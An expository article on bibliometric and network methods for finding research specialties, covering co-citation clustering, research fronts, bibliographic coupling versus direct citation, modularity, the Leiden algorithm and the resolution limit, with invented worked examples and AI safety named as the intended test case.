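# Bibliometric and network methods for detecting new research specialties, with AI safety as a test case

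## What a research specialty is, and what publication records show of it

A research specialty is a group of researchers who work on shared problems, use one another's results and train successors. Specialties are smaller than disciplines such as physics or psychology, and most have no department or official list of members. Since the 1960s, researchers who study science have used publication records to look for specialties, including ones too new to have a name. They examine who cites whom, who writes with whom and which words recur. Their field is bibliometrics, the quantitative study of publications, and the pictures it produces are called science maps. In recent years, such studies have mapped areas including AI safety, which is research on preventing unintended or harmful behaviour of AI systems.

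### The group and its neighbours

Steven Morris and Betsy van der Veer Martens define specialties as fairly small, self-organising groups whose members tend to study the same topics, go to the same conferences, publish in the same journals, and read and cite each other. Their definition, quoted in Hammarfelt's *Discipline* (2020), recurs in bibliometrics. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn, in the 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, put more weight on training. He wrote that members of a specialty have had similar educations and absorbed the same technical literature, and that they see themselves as responsible for a set of goals, including training their successors. Kuhn guessed that such a community typically has about a hundred members, sometimes far fewer. Hammarfelt cites later calculations that put the figure between 250 and 600 authors.

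A discipline is an institution. Hammarfelt argues that degrees, posts and control over a labour market make a discipline, and that shared subject matter alone is not enough. For example, universities can hire chemists to teach chemistry because other universities award chemistry degrees. A specialty can exist without these institutional supports, and one discipline usually contains many specialties.

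A topic is looser still. *Memetic search for overlapping topics* (2017) defines it as a focus on some piece of knowledge, shared by a number of researchers, that gives them a common frame for choosing problems and methods or for interpreting data. Topics overlap, and people can share one without forming a group. Kuhn's example is the theory of matter, which until about 1920 was a tool for many groups of specialists and belonged to no single community. The members of a specialty don't have to agree on theory either. Chemists in the early nineteenth century all worked with the combining weights that came out of Dalton's atomic theory, though some of them vehemently denied that atoms exist.

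A research front is the group of recent papers that build on a small, shared set of earlier ones. It shifts as new papers appear, so a specialty may outlast several fronts. The sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross, whose definition *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) discusses, use the term "scientific or intellectual movement" for collective efforts to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scientists. A specialty can exist without such resistance.

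### Two sides, three kinds of trace

Each of these definitions of a specialty combines a cognitive side and a social side. The cognitive side is what the members know and work on, namely their problems, methods and key texts. The social side is how they function as a group, through communication, training, posts and recognition. *Information Metrics (iMetrics)* (2012) requires both. A field with a distinct cognitive profile counts as a specialty in the sociological sense only if its practitioners also have much stronger ties with each other than with outsiders, even if they work in different departments.

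The condition matters because people can study a subject before a matching research community exists. According to Kuhn, there was no physics community until the middle of the nineteenth century, when parts of mathematics and natural philosophy merged to form one. People had studied heat long before that. A map of subjects for 1800 could therefore show heat correctly but mislead anyone who read it as a map of communities.

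A publication record has three kinds of trace to offer: references, author lists and text.

References show which earlier work a paper draws on, so they are mainly evidence of the cognitive side. Analysts use them to link papers in three ways. Direct citation links a paper to one that it cites. Co-citation links two papers that a later paper cites together, and bibliographic coupling links two papers that cite the same earlier one. Henry Small (1976), in *Structural Dynamics of Scientific Literature*, granted that citations are only a by-product of research, but held that most of them mark a real conceptual connection. He accepted both cognitive and social readings of the resulting structures. The social reading is weaker because, as *Co-Authorship Networks in the Digital Library Research Community* points out, people can cite authors they have never met, however long ago those authors wrote.

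Author lists are better evidence of a social tie, because writing a paper together usually means working together. However, Petrovich notes in *Science mapping* that technicians who did part of the work get no authorship, some people get authorship they did not earn, and others who earned it are left off. Very large collaborations also distort the evidence, as with a 2015 physics paper whose roughly 5,000 authors form some 12.5 million pairs of "collaborators". And author lists miss the many colleagues whom researchers know but never write with. *The relationship between acquaintanceship and coauthorship in scientific collaboration networks* (2011) compared the two kinds of tie among the same researchers and found 14 communities in the co-authorship network and 8 in the acquaintance network.

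Text (titles, abstracts, keywords, sometimes whole papers) also reflects the cognitive side of a specialty. It is useful even in applied fields where authors cite little. But as Petrovich also discusses, words change meaning between fields and over time, so two papers may share a term but have little else in common.

Much of a specialty's social side does not appear in publication records. Kuhn asked how one could have identified the phage group, the early molecular biologists who worked on viruses that infect bacteria, before it became famous. He proposed looking at who attended special conferences, who received drafts before publication, who wrote letters to whom, and who cited whom. A bibliographic database records only the citations.

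### Six papers and eight authors

An invented example shows how the traces become networks, and how two networks can give conflicting results. Researchers A, B, C and D work at one institute and E, F, G and H at another. Between them they write six papers on animal hearing.

| Paper | Subject | Authors | Cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bats | A, B | none of the six |
| 2 | bats | E, F | 1 |
| 3 | bats | F, G | 1, 2 |
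| 4 | whales | A, B, C | none of the six |
| 5 | whales | C, D | 4 |
| 6 | whales | E, G, H | 3, 4, 5 |

A network consists of nodes and the links that join them. In the citation network, each paper is a node, and a link joins two papers when one cites the other. There are seven links. The degree of a node is the number of links it has. Papers 3 and 6 have degree three, and the rest have degree two. A component is a set of nodes that are all connected, either directly or through other nodes in the set. All six papers form a single component, but only because paper 6 cites paper 3. A cluster is a set of nodes more closely linked to each other than to the rest of the network. The bat papers (1, 2, 3) form one cluster and the whale papers (4, 5, 6) form another, with six of the seven links inside these clusters.

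The nodes of the co-authorship network are the eight authors, and a link joins any two who have written a paper together. Links can be weighted by the number of joint papers, which gives the link between A and B a weight of two and the other eight links a weight of one. The network has two components, A to D and E to H, with no links between them. Sorting the papers by their authors' component puts papers 1, 4 and 5 in one group and papers 2, 3 and 6 in the other.

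Paper 1 therefore belongs with 2 and 3 by citation, and with 4 and 5 by authorship. Both groupings are correct, but the citation network has recovered two subjects and the co-authorship network two workplaces, and quite possibly neither has recovered a specialty. The table doesn't show whether the bat researchers at both institutes meet every year and referee each other's work, or whether all eight regard themselves as students of animal hearing and would find the split between bats and whales silly.

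A cluster may also be an accident. To check, analysts use a null model, a randomised version of the data that shows what a measure would be without the claimed structure. Six papers can form 15 pairs, of which six lie inside the two clusters. If seven links fall on the 15 pairs at random, on average 2.8 of them land inside, against six in the invented data, and the chance of six is 1 in 715. That figure overstates the evidence, because the two clusters were not named in advance but are the best of the ten possible ways to split six papers into threes. The chance that at least one of those ten splits does this well is about 1 in 70. A null model therefore has to include the same search on the randomised data that the algorithm ran on the original data.

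*On the relationship between the structural and socioacademic communities* (Rodriguez and Pepe, 2008) used random simulation in a similar way on a real research group, which spanned several institutions and studied sensor networks and wireless communication. Of the researchers' characteristics it compared with the clusters in their co-authorship network, department and institution matched best. The clusters therefore looked much like the two institutes in the table, even though the project was designed to cross departmental and institutional lines.

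Co-authorship and citation networks can also differ across a whole field. *A review on the use of complex networks in science education research* (2026) reports a co-authorship network with 52 separate components, most of them confined to a single category of research article. The largest component of the field's citation network has 6,592 authors and more than 32,000 links, and an algorithm found 21 communities in it, three of them major. The review concludes that small groups that hardly collaborate with each other draw on a partly shared intellectual foundation.

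Intellectual and social groupings sometimes match. In *Intellectual and social similarity among scholarly journals*, Baccini, Barabesi and colleagues (2019) grouped journals separately by co-citation, shared authors and shared editors, and found that the three groupings were associated. However, journals are large units and one journal may serve several specialties, so agreement at that scale does not guarantee agreement among groups of a hundred people.

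*Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas* (2026) follows a common practice in keeping only the largest component of a co-citation network, as the field's principal intellectual base. This is sensible for an established field, but it can miss new specialties, because a handful of papers that nobody yet cites alongside the main literature would sit in one of the small components that the analyst discards.

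### From the research front to early detection

Before the 1960s, people classified knowledge from the top down. As Petrovich describes it, they began with a scheme of categories and then placed books and papers in it, as library classifications such as Dewey's do. The Science Citation Index, which Eugene Garfield created at the Institute for Scientific Information in Philadelphia, made it possible to work from the bottom up. It recorded the references in journal articles across the sciences, and researchers could use these links to group papers without defining the groups beforehand.

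Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, saw the use of this in 1965. Working with early data from the index, Price estimated that about half of all references scatter over the whole of the earlier literature, while the other half tie new papers tightly to a small number of recent ones. He called this tightly knit edge the research front. His most vivid evidence came from a closed literature, some 200 papers on N-rays, a form of radiation that physicists reported at the start of the twentieth century and that turned out not to exist. Papers in the series mostly cited the few dozen that came just before them, plus the occasional review. (The front was perfectly real even though the rays were not, which is worth remembering: a citation pattern is evidence that people were building on each other's work, whatever the work was worth.)

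Price also suggested that the front of science as a whole divides into strips, each the work of a few hundred people at most. Identifying the strips would produce a map of current research. Price offered this link between papers and groups of people as a conjecture, based on a rough look at which journals cite which. Four years later, Kuhn pointed to the work of Price and Garfield and expected that someone would succeed in identifying scientific communities by such methods.

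Small used co-citation, grouping heavily cited papers that later authors often cited together. He called the structure of science "invisible" because it results from many small, partly private acts whose overall shape no participant can see. The hope of detecting specialties early comes from the fact that the index will show researchers citing a new set of papers together even if no one has yet founded a journal or coined a name. Small compared the clusters for 1973 and 1974 and found that 651 of the 1,702 clusters for 1974 contained no document from any 1973 cluster. He suggested that such clusters may mark new areas of research emerging. According to Clarivate, which now owns the index, Price called the work revolutionary and imagined a "giant atlas" of scientific papers that would stay up to date in real time.

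But 651 new specialties in one year is hard to believe. The new clusters averaged about three cited documents each, and Small himself made the inference conditional on someone showing that the clusters correspond to new areas of knowledge. Garfield's chapter *Mapping the Structure of Science* concludes that the first experiments gave strong evidence that co-citation clusters exist in the data, but "considerably less conclusive" evidence that they represent specialties. Much of the evidence for specialties came from the titles of papers, whose words formed sensible patterns within and between clusters. Title words can confirm that a cluster has a subject, but not that the people who wrote the papers train students together or have even met.

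Later work often makes a narrower claim. *Granularity of algorithmically constructed publication-level classifications of research publications* (2019) aims to identify the publications in each specialty rather than its researchers. Hammarfelt complains that the word "discipline" in bibliometric studies often obscures what the analyst examined, which is a particular set of documents in a database. The same complaint applies to "specialty". An algorithm will return groups of papers or people from almost any publication record, so someone still has to ask whether each group is a specialty, with shared problems and a community that keeps working on them, or only has a subject, a workplace or a citation habit in common.

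## Co-citation clusters and research fronts

Small's 1976 clusters use a measure he had proposed in *Co‐citation in the scientific literature* (1973), which counts the later papers that cite both of two documents to estimate how closely the two are related. The Science Citation Index made this simple, because a researcher could look up the papers citing each document and count the entries on both lists. Small tried the measure on particle physics and found links that broadly agreed with direct citation but differed a good deal from bibliographic coupling. Irina Marshakova, in Moscow, had the same idea independently, as Garfield notes in *Co-Citation Analysis of the Scientific Literature* (1993).

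Bibliographic coupling depends on the reference lists of two papers, which don't change after publication, whereas co-citation depends on later papers citing both, so a link can strengthen for years or fade. In *Mapping the Structure of Science*, Garfield gives this as a reason to prefer co-citation for studying a structure that changes. However, co-citation is slow to detect new work, because a paper has no co-citation links when it appears and can't enter a cluster until enough other authors have read it and published work that cites it.

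### From reference lists to clusters

At the Institute for Scientific Information, Small and his colleagues turned the measure into a routine:

1. Take a fixed period of the index, usually a year, and keep only the documents that many papers cited in that period.
2. For each pair of these documents, count the papers that cite both.
3. Normalise the count, which means adjusting it for how often papers cite each document separately.
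4. Link the pairs whose normalised count reaches a threshold.
5. Group the linked documents into clusters.
6. Collect the papers that cite the documents in each cluster. These papers are the research front.

Suppose that 40 papers cite document A, 30 cite document B, and 20 cite both. There are two common ways to normalise the 20. The cosine divides it by the square root of the product of the separate counts, which gives 20/√(40 × 30) = 0.58. The Jaccard coefficient divides it by the number of papers that cite at least one of the two (40 + 30 − 20 = 50), which gives 20/50 = 0.40. Both measures run from 0 to 1, but a threshold chosen for one cannot be used for the other.

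Normalising corrects for documents that are cited very widely. Suppose 2,000 papers cite a standard laboratory method, including 30 of the 40 that cite A. On raw counts, A is closer to the method (30) than to B (20). The cosine for A and the method is only 0.11 and the Jaccard coefficient 0.015, so A is much closer to B on either measure. Small and Sweeney (1985), in *Clustering the Science Citation Index Using Co-citations*, report that the institute began with raw counts, moved to Jaccard in 1975 and later chose the cosine because it copes better with pairs in which one document has far more citations than the other. For example, if only ten papers cite a document but all ten also cite A, the cosine is 0.50 and the Jaccard coefficient 0.25.

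In *A new approach for detecting scientific specialties from raw cocitation networks*, Wallace, Gingras and Duhon (2008) object that every similarity measure needs a more or less arbitrary threshold. They instead use a newer algorithm that works on the raw co-citation counts.

For step 5, the institute chose single-link clustering, in which a document joins a cluster if it has a link to any one member. For example, four documents might form a chain, with cosines of 0.58 between A and B, 0.35 between B and C, and 0.60 between C and D. At a threshold of 0.3, all three links count and the four documents form one cluster, even if no paper has cited A and D together. At 0.4, the link between B and C no longer counts, which leaves two clusters, A with B and C with D.

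The link between B and C determines whether there is one cluster or two. If 30 papers cite B, 27 cite C and 10 cite both, the cosine is 0.351, which is just enough for one cluster at a threshold of 0.35. If one of those ten papers had not cited B, the cosine would be 0.32 and there would be two clusters. In a 1993 paper that Garfield reprinted, Small conceded that single-link clusters are unstable in this way. He mentions complete-link clustering as an alternative, which admits a document only if it has links to every existing member and produces tight, isolated blocks. He said he stayed with single-link because it is simple to use on very large files.

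To deal with long chains, Small and Sweeney capped cluster size, at 49 cited documents in their experiment. If a cluster exceeds the cap, the program raises the threshold for that cluster alone until it splits into small enough pieces. They justified having a cap by Price's conjecture that an informal research community can't hold together much beyond a hundred people, and they noted that earlier clusters had averaged about a hundred citing authors. That agreement is weak evidence about specialties, because they got their hundred by multiplying about six cited works by 17 citations each, which counts each co-citing paper at least twice. Also, if a program enforces a size limit, the sizes of its clusters can't confirm that real groups have one.

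### The cited core and the citing front

The clustered documents are the cited core, and the recent papers that cite them are the citing front. The core shows what current work draws on, and the front shows who is doing that work and on what problems. Authors in the core may have changed subject long ago or died, so an analyst looking for a specialty's present members should begin with the front.

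A core document can belong to only one cluster, but a citing paper belongs to every front whose core it cites. In the 1974 data analyzed in Small (1976), citing papers that belonged to at least one front belonged to 1.6 on average.

In *Research fronts* (1994), Garfield explains that a paper needed to cite only one core document to be included in a front, and describes a weight that recorded how many each paper cited. For one very active front of 1992, four papers cited five core documents, 55 cited four, 366 cited three and 1,519 cited two. About 6,200 others cited only one, so only about a quarter of the papers had cited two or more core documents together. Garfield warned that a low weight might mean the paper was only loosely relevant. He also noted that the people who wrote the core and citing papers "may or may not be members" of the research community in question.

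### The first large test

Small and Belver Griffith applied the method across the natural sciences in 1974. According to *Mapping the Structure of Science*, they took the first quarter of the 1972 index, which held about 93,800 papers from 2,400 journals, and kept the 1,832 documents with at least ten citations in those three months. Of the roughly 1.7 million possible pairs of these documents, 20,414 (1.2%) had been co-cited, mostly once or twice. Small and Griffith did not yet normalise co-citation counts, so their thresholds are plain numbers of co-citing papers.

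| Threshold | Clusters of three or more documents | Documents in the largest cluster | Documents with no qualifying link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44 | 801 | 522 |
| 6 | 47 | 200 | 1,238 |
| 10 | 18 | 72 | 1,639 |

A higher threshold breaks up the largest cluster, but it also dissolves small ones. At a threshold of ten, about 90% of the documents drop out.

Many of the smaller clusters matched recognizable subjects, such as plate tectonics, the viral hepatitis antigen and the crystal structure of enzymes. For two physics clusters, Small and Griffith listed the four most common words in the titles of papers citing each document. They found, for instance, a progression from nuclear reactions to fission along the links between documents.

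The 801-document cluster did not correspond to a specialty. It covered most of biomedicine, and raising the threshold shrank it without giving it a single subject. Papers on laboratory methods caused the problem. Of the 31 most heavily co-cited documents left at a threshold of ten, 29 described techniques, such as Lowry's procedure for measuring proteins, that biologists with nothing else in common all cited. The cluster therefore reflected shared techniques, whereas a specialty is defined by shared problems. When Small and Griffith removed the 29 methods papers and clustered the other 772 documents at a threshold of four, they got 74 clusters, each about as narrow as a specialty. Normalisation later made the manual removal unnecessary.

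Garfield was confident that the clusters exist in the data because the documents could have failed to link or could have merged into one giant cluster, and neither happened. This rules out only the two extremes, and a null model with shuffled references would be a stricter test.

The map of the clusters linked computer science to biomedicine and chemistry but not to mathematics, because hardly any mathematics had passed the cut-off of ten citations. Mathematicians cite sparingly, so using the same citation threshold for every field excludes even work they consider important.

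Small and Sweeney later tried to correct this with fractional counting, which gives each citing paper a total weight of one, divided equally among its references. A document cited by four papers with 5, 10, 15 and 20 references then scores 1/5 + 1/10 + 1/15 + 1/20 = 0.42 instead of 4. Small and Sweeney ran both methods on the 1979 index. With whole counts and one fixed threshold, 13 of 2,317 clusters were in mathematics and 73% were biomedical. With fractional counts and the size cap, 175 of 3,932 were in mathematics and 61% were biomedical. Because the data were the same, the increase in mathematics clusters came from the change in method. A specialty may therefore be missing from a co-citation map only because papers in its field have short reference lists.

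### Half the documents change in a year

Small (1976) compared clusters from 1973 and 1974, using a minimum of 15 citations per document and a Jaccard threshold of 0.16. The two years had similar numbers of clusters but very different contents. Only half of the 8,042 documents in the 1973 clusters were in any cluster a year later, and 55% of the 1974 documents were new. Clusters lasted somewhat better than individual documents. Of the 1973 clusters, 62% continued, though Small counted a cluster as continuing if at least one of its documents reappeared in a 1974 cluster. Among the continuing clusters, 83% remained single clusters and the rest split.

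Small concluded that research fronts change very quickly, but some of this turnover must come from the cut-offs. A document with 15 citations in 1973 and 14 in 1974 drops out of the data, although almost as many people are using it as before. In the 1993 paper, Small observed that very small changes decide whether items near a threshold are included. The new clusters were the most exposed to this effect because they were so small. A cluster of three can disappear when it loses one or two links. To separate real change from the effect of the cut-offs, one could repeat the comparison with slightly different cut-offs and see which new clusters survive.

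The maps also left out most of the literature. About half of the highly cited documents did not fall into any cluster, and the clusters covered about 18% of the year's papers, some 74,000. The other 82% included papers that cited no highly cited documents.

### What a cited paper stands for

Small argued that a much-cited paper becomes a symbol for the particular concept, method or finding that authors usually have in mind when they cite it. On this view, a co-citation links two concepts, and a cluster shows which concepts a group of researchers uses together. *Research Fronts 2014* (2014) traces this interpretation back to the 1973 paper, where Small described co-citation patterns in terms of "the association or co-occurrence of ideas".

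If this is right, different authors should cite the same paper for much the same idea. Small and Greenlee (1980), in *Citation Context Analysis of a Co-citation Cluster*, tested this on recombinant DNA, then a new and controversial technique for splicing genes from one organism into another. Their cluster, from the 1976 index, had a core of 47 documents and a front of 475 papers. For each core document, they took about nine citing papers and read the sentences around the reference, 414 passages in all. They then identified the most common idea for each document and calculated the share of its passages that expressed it.

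Agreement averaged 76%. A 1972 paper by the geneticist Stanley Cohen and colleagues, for example, was cited for "transformation", a way of getting bacteria to take up DNA, in 87% of cases, while a 1974 paper had only 30% agreement. An earlier sample of very highly cited chemistry papers had averaged 87%, and Small and Greenlee had expected a lower figure for work so recent. These percentages are rough, since they rest on only nine passages per document, and the two researchers settled on each label after reading the passages, which tends to raise agreement. Still, 76% is hard to explain if authors cite at random or just for decoration.

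The agreement was already 80% among the first references to Cohen's 1972 paper, from 1972 and 1973. Biologists knew what the paper meant almost at once, perhaps from drafts or meetings. It took longer to show up in the citation index only because citations take time to accumulate.

The reading gave less support to the idea that one cluster is one specialty. Small and Greenlee divided the core into four regions. Only 14 of the 47 documents were about recombinant DNA itself. The others dealt with drug-resistance genes that move between bacteria, enzymes that cut DNA, and genes that occur in many copies. A single link connected each of these three regions to the recombinant-DNA papers, as with B and C in the chain above. The passages behind the three links showed three different relations. One link joined two successive steps of an experiment, cutting the DNA and inserting it into a virus. Another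 joined an old problem to a new technique for studying it, although the papers in that region had used older techniques. The cluster had grown from four documents in 1974, and by 1976 it combined several lines of research.

As a further check, Small and Greenlee compared the core with a history of the field that Cohen had written for *Scientific American* in 1975. The cluster included papers on nearly every development in the article. It had none on the 1967 discovery of enzymes that repair breaks in DNA, and it was missing one paper on the cutting enzymes because that paper had 12 citations and the cut-off was 16. The match is encouraging, but the article is not an independent check, because Cohen was an author of six of the 14 recombinant-DNA papers and so was partly describing his own work.

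### Research fronts today

Clarivate still builds research fronts this way and publishes a yearly selection with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The core now consists of Highly Cited Papers from its Essential Science Indicators database, which are those in the top 1% by citations for their field and year of publication. Ranking papers within their field removes much of the old bias against mathematics, and ranking them within their year gives recent papers a better chance of inclusion. Clarivate uses "Research Front" for the core and its citing papers together, a broader meaning than Price's.

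Clarivate's *Twelfth Annual “Research Fronts Report” Highlights Hot and Emerging Fields* (2025) describes how analysts selected fronts for the 2025 edition. They started from more than 12,000 fronts, built from papers published and cited between 2019 and 2024, merged the database's 22 fields into 11, and looked for fronts whose cores were both highly cited and recent. They selected 110 "hot" fronts, plus 18 "emerging" ones with especially recent cores. The 2026 edition, due out on 9 December, draws on 14,337 fronts and selects ten hot ones in each of the 11 fields, plus 13 emerging ones, according to the launch notice on the Chinese science news site ScienceNet (科学网), *2026研究前沿发布暨研讨会* (2026).

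Clarivate's research fronts depend partly on human judgement. The raw links come from researchers' own citations, but people chose the 1% cut-off and the quota of ten hot fronts per field, which is filled even in a year with few notable developments. Clarivate nonetheless presents the method as free of human judgement and counts this as an advantage. Small and Greenlee were more open about their own two thresholds, which they called arbitrary apart from the limits of computer time and the cluster sizes they wanted.

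The two old limits also remain. The 2025 edition came out that December with data ending in 2024, so it could not include a line of work that began in early 2025. "Emerging" here means that the core papers are young, which doesn't show that a new group has formed around them. Papers outside the top 1% can enter only as citing papers. A few dozen researchers might share problems, use one another's results and train students for years, but if none of their papers ranks that high, the group will have no front of its own.

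## How the choice of link and algorithm changes the clusters

Small and Griffith used co-citation for their 1974 map partly because computing power was limited. Klavans and Boyack (2015), in *Which type of citation analysis generates the most accurate taxonomy*, estimate that direct citation would have required clustering nearly 400,000 documents, which nobody could do at the time. Co-citation let Small and Griffith work with only the most cited ones. The first direct-citation map of all science did not appear until 2012, when Ludo Waltman and Nees Jan van Eck clustered about ten million papers. Analysts can now choose among three kinds of link and many algorithms, and different choices give different clusters.

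### Three kinds of link

The six invented papers on animal hearing show how much the choice of link affects the clusters. Papers 1 to 3 are about bats, and papers 4 to 6 are about whales.

| Link | Groups among the six papers | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Direct citation | 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6, with one link between them | none |
| Bibliographic coupling | 2, 3 and 5, 6 | 1, 4 |
| Co-citation | 1, 2 and 3, 4, 5 | 6 |

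Bibliographic coupling joins papers 2 and 3 because both cite paper 1, and papers 5 and 6 because both cite paper 4. Co-citation groups paper 3, on bats, with two whale papers because paper 6 cites all three. It leaves out paper 6 because no one has cited it yet.

A new paper can enter a bibliographic-coupling cluster on the day it appears if it shares references with another paper. Direct citation is just as fast if the new paper cites something in the dataset. Co-citation is slower. A new paper can join a citing front at once if the front already has a core, but a new specialty may not have one.

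Each type of link misses some connections between papers. Bibliographic coupling can't connect two groups that work on the same problem but cite different literatures. Direct citation leaves out any paper that neither cites nor is cited by another paper in the data, so it needs many years of papers to work well.

The differences are large in real data too. Boyack and Klavans (2010), in *Co-Citation Analysis, Bibliographic Coupling, and Direct Citation*, describe a 2005 study in which Jarneving applied bibliographic coupling and co-citation to a sample from about 73,000 articles. After cut-offs for link strength and cluster size, bibliographic coupling placed 1,691 articles in 88 clusters, and co-citation placed 2,094 in 96. Only 612 articles were in both sets, and Jarneving could not say which method was more accurate.

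### Two accuracy tests, two winners

Boyack and Klavans tried to settle this with two measures, applied to 2,153,769 biomedical articles from 2004 to 2008. The first, textual coherence, was how closely the wording of each article resembled that of its cluster, compared with random clusters of the same size. The second used 571,405 links between articles and grants from the US National Institutes of Health. They assumed that articles funded by the same grant are about related work, so an accurate map should concentrate them in fewer clusters. Starting with the clusters richest in grant-funded articles, they added clusters until they had covered 80% of the links, then calculated what share of the articles in those clusters acknowledged a grant.

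| Method | Articles placed | Textual coherence | Grant score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bibliographic coupling | 96.6% | 0.0860 | 0.271 |
| Co-citation | 98.4% | 0.0817 | 0.262 |
| Direct citation | 92.7% | 0.0614 | 0.248 |
| Bibliographic coupling plus words | 96.8% | 0.0875 | 0.275 |

Bibliographic coupling performed slightly better than co-citation, and direct citation performed worst. Adding words from titles and abstracts helped slightly, although a test based on wording favours methods that use words. Direct citation did best for grants that fund equipment, so even within one study the ranking depended on which grants the analysts counted.

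Five years later, Klavans and Boyack reached almost the opposite conclusion. This time they used 37,207 articles from 2010 that each had at least 100 references. They assumed that such an article usually brings together the literature on one topic, so an accurate map should put most of its references in the same cluster. For each article, they squared the share of its references in each cluster and added up the squares. An article scores 1 if all its references are in one cluster, and 0.1 if they are spread evenly over ten.

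One of the 37,207 articles was about science maps and had 92 usable references. Direct citation put 44 of these references in one cluster, bibliographic coupling put 39 in one, and co-citation put at most seven in any one. Their scores were 0.244, 0.186 and 0.030, respectively. In maps of about 100,000 clusters each, direct citation scored highest for 86.1% of all the articles, bibliographic coupling for 13.7%, and co-citation for very few.

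Klavans and Boyack attribute the reversal mainly to the time window. In the 2010 study, references to documents more than five years old produced no direct-citation links. The later direct-citation map used papers from 1996 to 2012 plus the older documents they cited, 48.5 million in all. Bibliographic coupling used only papers from 2010, and co-citation used three years of citing papers. The aim had also changed from mapping current research to mapping topics over their whole history.

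The later yardstick also favours direct citation, because an article's references are direct citations. Klavans and Boyack acknowledge this circularity but reply that the test articles supplied only 0.9% of the links in the direct-citation map. Direct citation still had some advantage, because they chose test articles with at least 80% of their references in that map and counted each reference missing from another map as a separate cluster. The smaller maps therefore lost points for missing references as well as for inaccurate clustering.

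For a specialty only a few years old, the 2010 test is the better guide, and it supports using bibliographic coupling, preferably with words added. Direct citation is suited to tracing an established specialty over decades.

### Modularity

After choosing a link, the analyst needs an algorithm to divide the network. Many algorithms look for the division with the highest modularity, which measures how far the links inside clusters exceed the number expected by chance:

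Q = (1/2m) Σ [Aᵢⱼ − γ kᵢkⱼ/2m] δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

- Aᵢⱼ is 1 if papers i and j have a link and 0 if they don't. In a weighted network, it is the weight of the link.
- kᵢ and kⱼ are the degrees of the two papers, and m is the number of links in the network. If someone rewired the network at random but kept every paper's degree, kᵢkⱼ/2m is roughly the number of links one would expect between i and j.
- δ(cᵢ, cⱼ) is 1 if the two papers are in the same cluster and 0 otherwise, so only pairs inside clusters count.
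- γ is the resolution parameter, which sets how heavily the expected links count against the real ones.
- Σ adds up the results for every i and j, and dividing by 2m keeps Q from exceeding 1.

In the direct-citation network of the six papers, m is 7. The bat and whale clusters each contain three links, against 1.75 expected by chance. With γ = 1, Q is 2 × (3 − 1.75)/7 = 0.36. Putting all six papers in one cluster gives a Q of 0.

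A higher resolution γ produces more and smaller clusters. For the six papers, the division into bats and whales has the highest Q for any γ between about 0.29 and 2.33. At 0.2, a single cluster has the highest Q. At 2.5, papers 3 and 6 each form a separate cluster. By changing the resolution and the minimum cluster size, Klavans and Boyack got 114, 849, 10,059 or 91,726 clusters from the same direct-citation links. They prefer the most detailed map for most policy questions but say that the right level probably depends on the question. An analyst who reports a number of clusters without the resolution therefore tells readers very little about how many specialties there are.

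### What the Leiden algorithm repairs

Large networks have too many possible divisions to check them all, so algorithms look for a good one by trial. The Louvain algorithm, which Wallace and colleagues used on their raw co-citation counts, starts with every node in its own cluster. It moves nodes one at a time into a neighbour's cluster whenever that raises Q. When no move helps, it turns each cluster into a single node and repeats the process on the smaller network.

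This can go wrong when only one paper connects two halves of a cluster. If Louvain moves that paper to another cluster, the halves are no longer linked. Moving any one of the remaining papers to another cluster may still not improve Q, so Louvain keeps the two halves together as one cluster. Once it has turned them into a single node, it can't separate them.

*From Louvain to Leiden* (Traag, Waltman and van Eck, 2018) found that up to 16% of Louvain's clusters in six large networks were internally disconnected and up to 25% were badly connected. In a citation network of nearly ten million Web of Science documents, more than 5% of clusters were disconnected after one run. Running Louvain again on its own result raised Q but produced more disconnected clusters.

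Their replacement, the Leiden algorithm, adds a step before it turns clusters into nodes. It breaks each cluster down into single papers and rebuilds it from well-connected parts, so it can separate the two halves. They proved that every cluster it returns is connected. However, after the first run, Leiden had a larger share of badly connected clusters than Louvain, and it did better only from the second run on. On the Web of Science network, it took more than 750 runs on average to reach one that changed nothing.

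Leiden finds better divisions by a given measure. If the measure itself favours the wrong clusters, Leiden will find those more reliably.

### How a small specialty can vanish

Fortunato and Barthélemy proved in *Resolution limit in community detection* that modularity favours the wrong clusters in some networks. Suppose two groups have l internal links each, one link between them, and one link each to the rest of the network. Each group has a total degree of 2l + 2, so the number of links expected between them by chance is (2l + 2)²/2m. If that number is below one, the single real link exceeds it, and merging the groups raises Q at γ = 1. This happens whenever l is below about √(m/2).

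In a network with a million links, that threshold is about 707. A merged pair can therefore have up to about 1,414 internal links, or √(2m), and any cluster with fewer links than this may contain two or more separate groups. Larger groups can also merge if they share more links.

Fortunato and Barthélemy give an example with 30 groups of five nodes arranged in a ring. Each node is linked to every other node in its group, and a single link joins each group to the next. The correct division into 30 groups has a modularity (Q) of 0.876, but merging neighbouring groups in pairs gives 0.888, so an algorithm that maximizes Q returns 15 groups.

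A young specialty of 100 papers, each citing six others in the group, has 600 internal links, which is below the threshold of about 707 for a million-link network. The threshold rises with the size of the database, doubling to about 1,414 if the network grows to four million links. A specialty could therefore vanish from the map because other fields had grown, even if it had not changed itself. The problem is common in practice. Fortunato and Barthélemy estimated that over 95% of the 1,684 clusters earlier researchers had found in a network of products that Amazon recommends together were small enough to need checking.

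Raising γ lowers the threshold (γ = 4 halves it) but may break up large groups that belong together. The Constant Potts Model instead replaces the chance expectation with a fixed density of links. Clusters should have at least that density inside and less between them, however large the rest of the network is. Traag and colleagues regard this as a solution to the resolution limit. *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) argues that the definition behind this claim does not cover the whole problem. The analyst still has to choose the density, and one that suits biomedicine may be too high for mathematicians, who cite much less.

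### Clusters that come from chance

Algorithms can also find clusters where there are none. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, studied random networks in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link. With 200 nodes and a 2% chance, an arbitrary division into seven equal groups would leave about eight links inside each group. The best division typically had about 36 links inside each group, because there are so many ways to divide 200 nodes that one of them nearly always groups many linked nodes together by chance.

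The Q of that division is about 0.5. Fortunato and Barthélemy mention 0.3 to 0.4 as the level above which clusters are usually real, but warn that Q means nothing by itself. Guimerà and colleagues recommend always comparing it with the value for random networks. Even a convincing difference shows only that the network as a whole has some structure, so a particular cluster, such as a small and apparently new one, could still be accidental.

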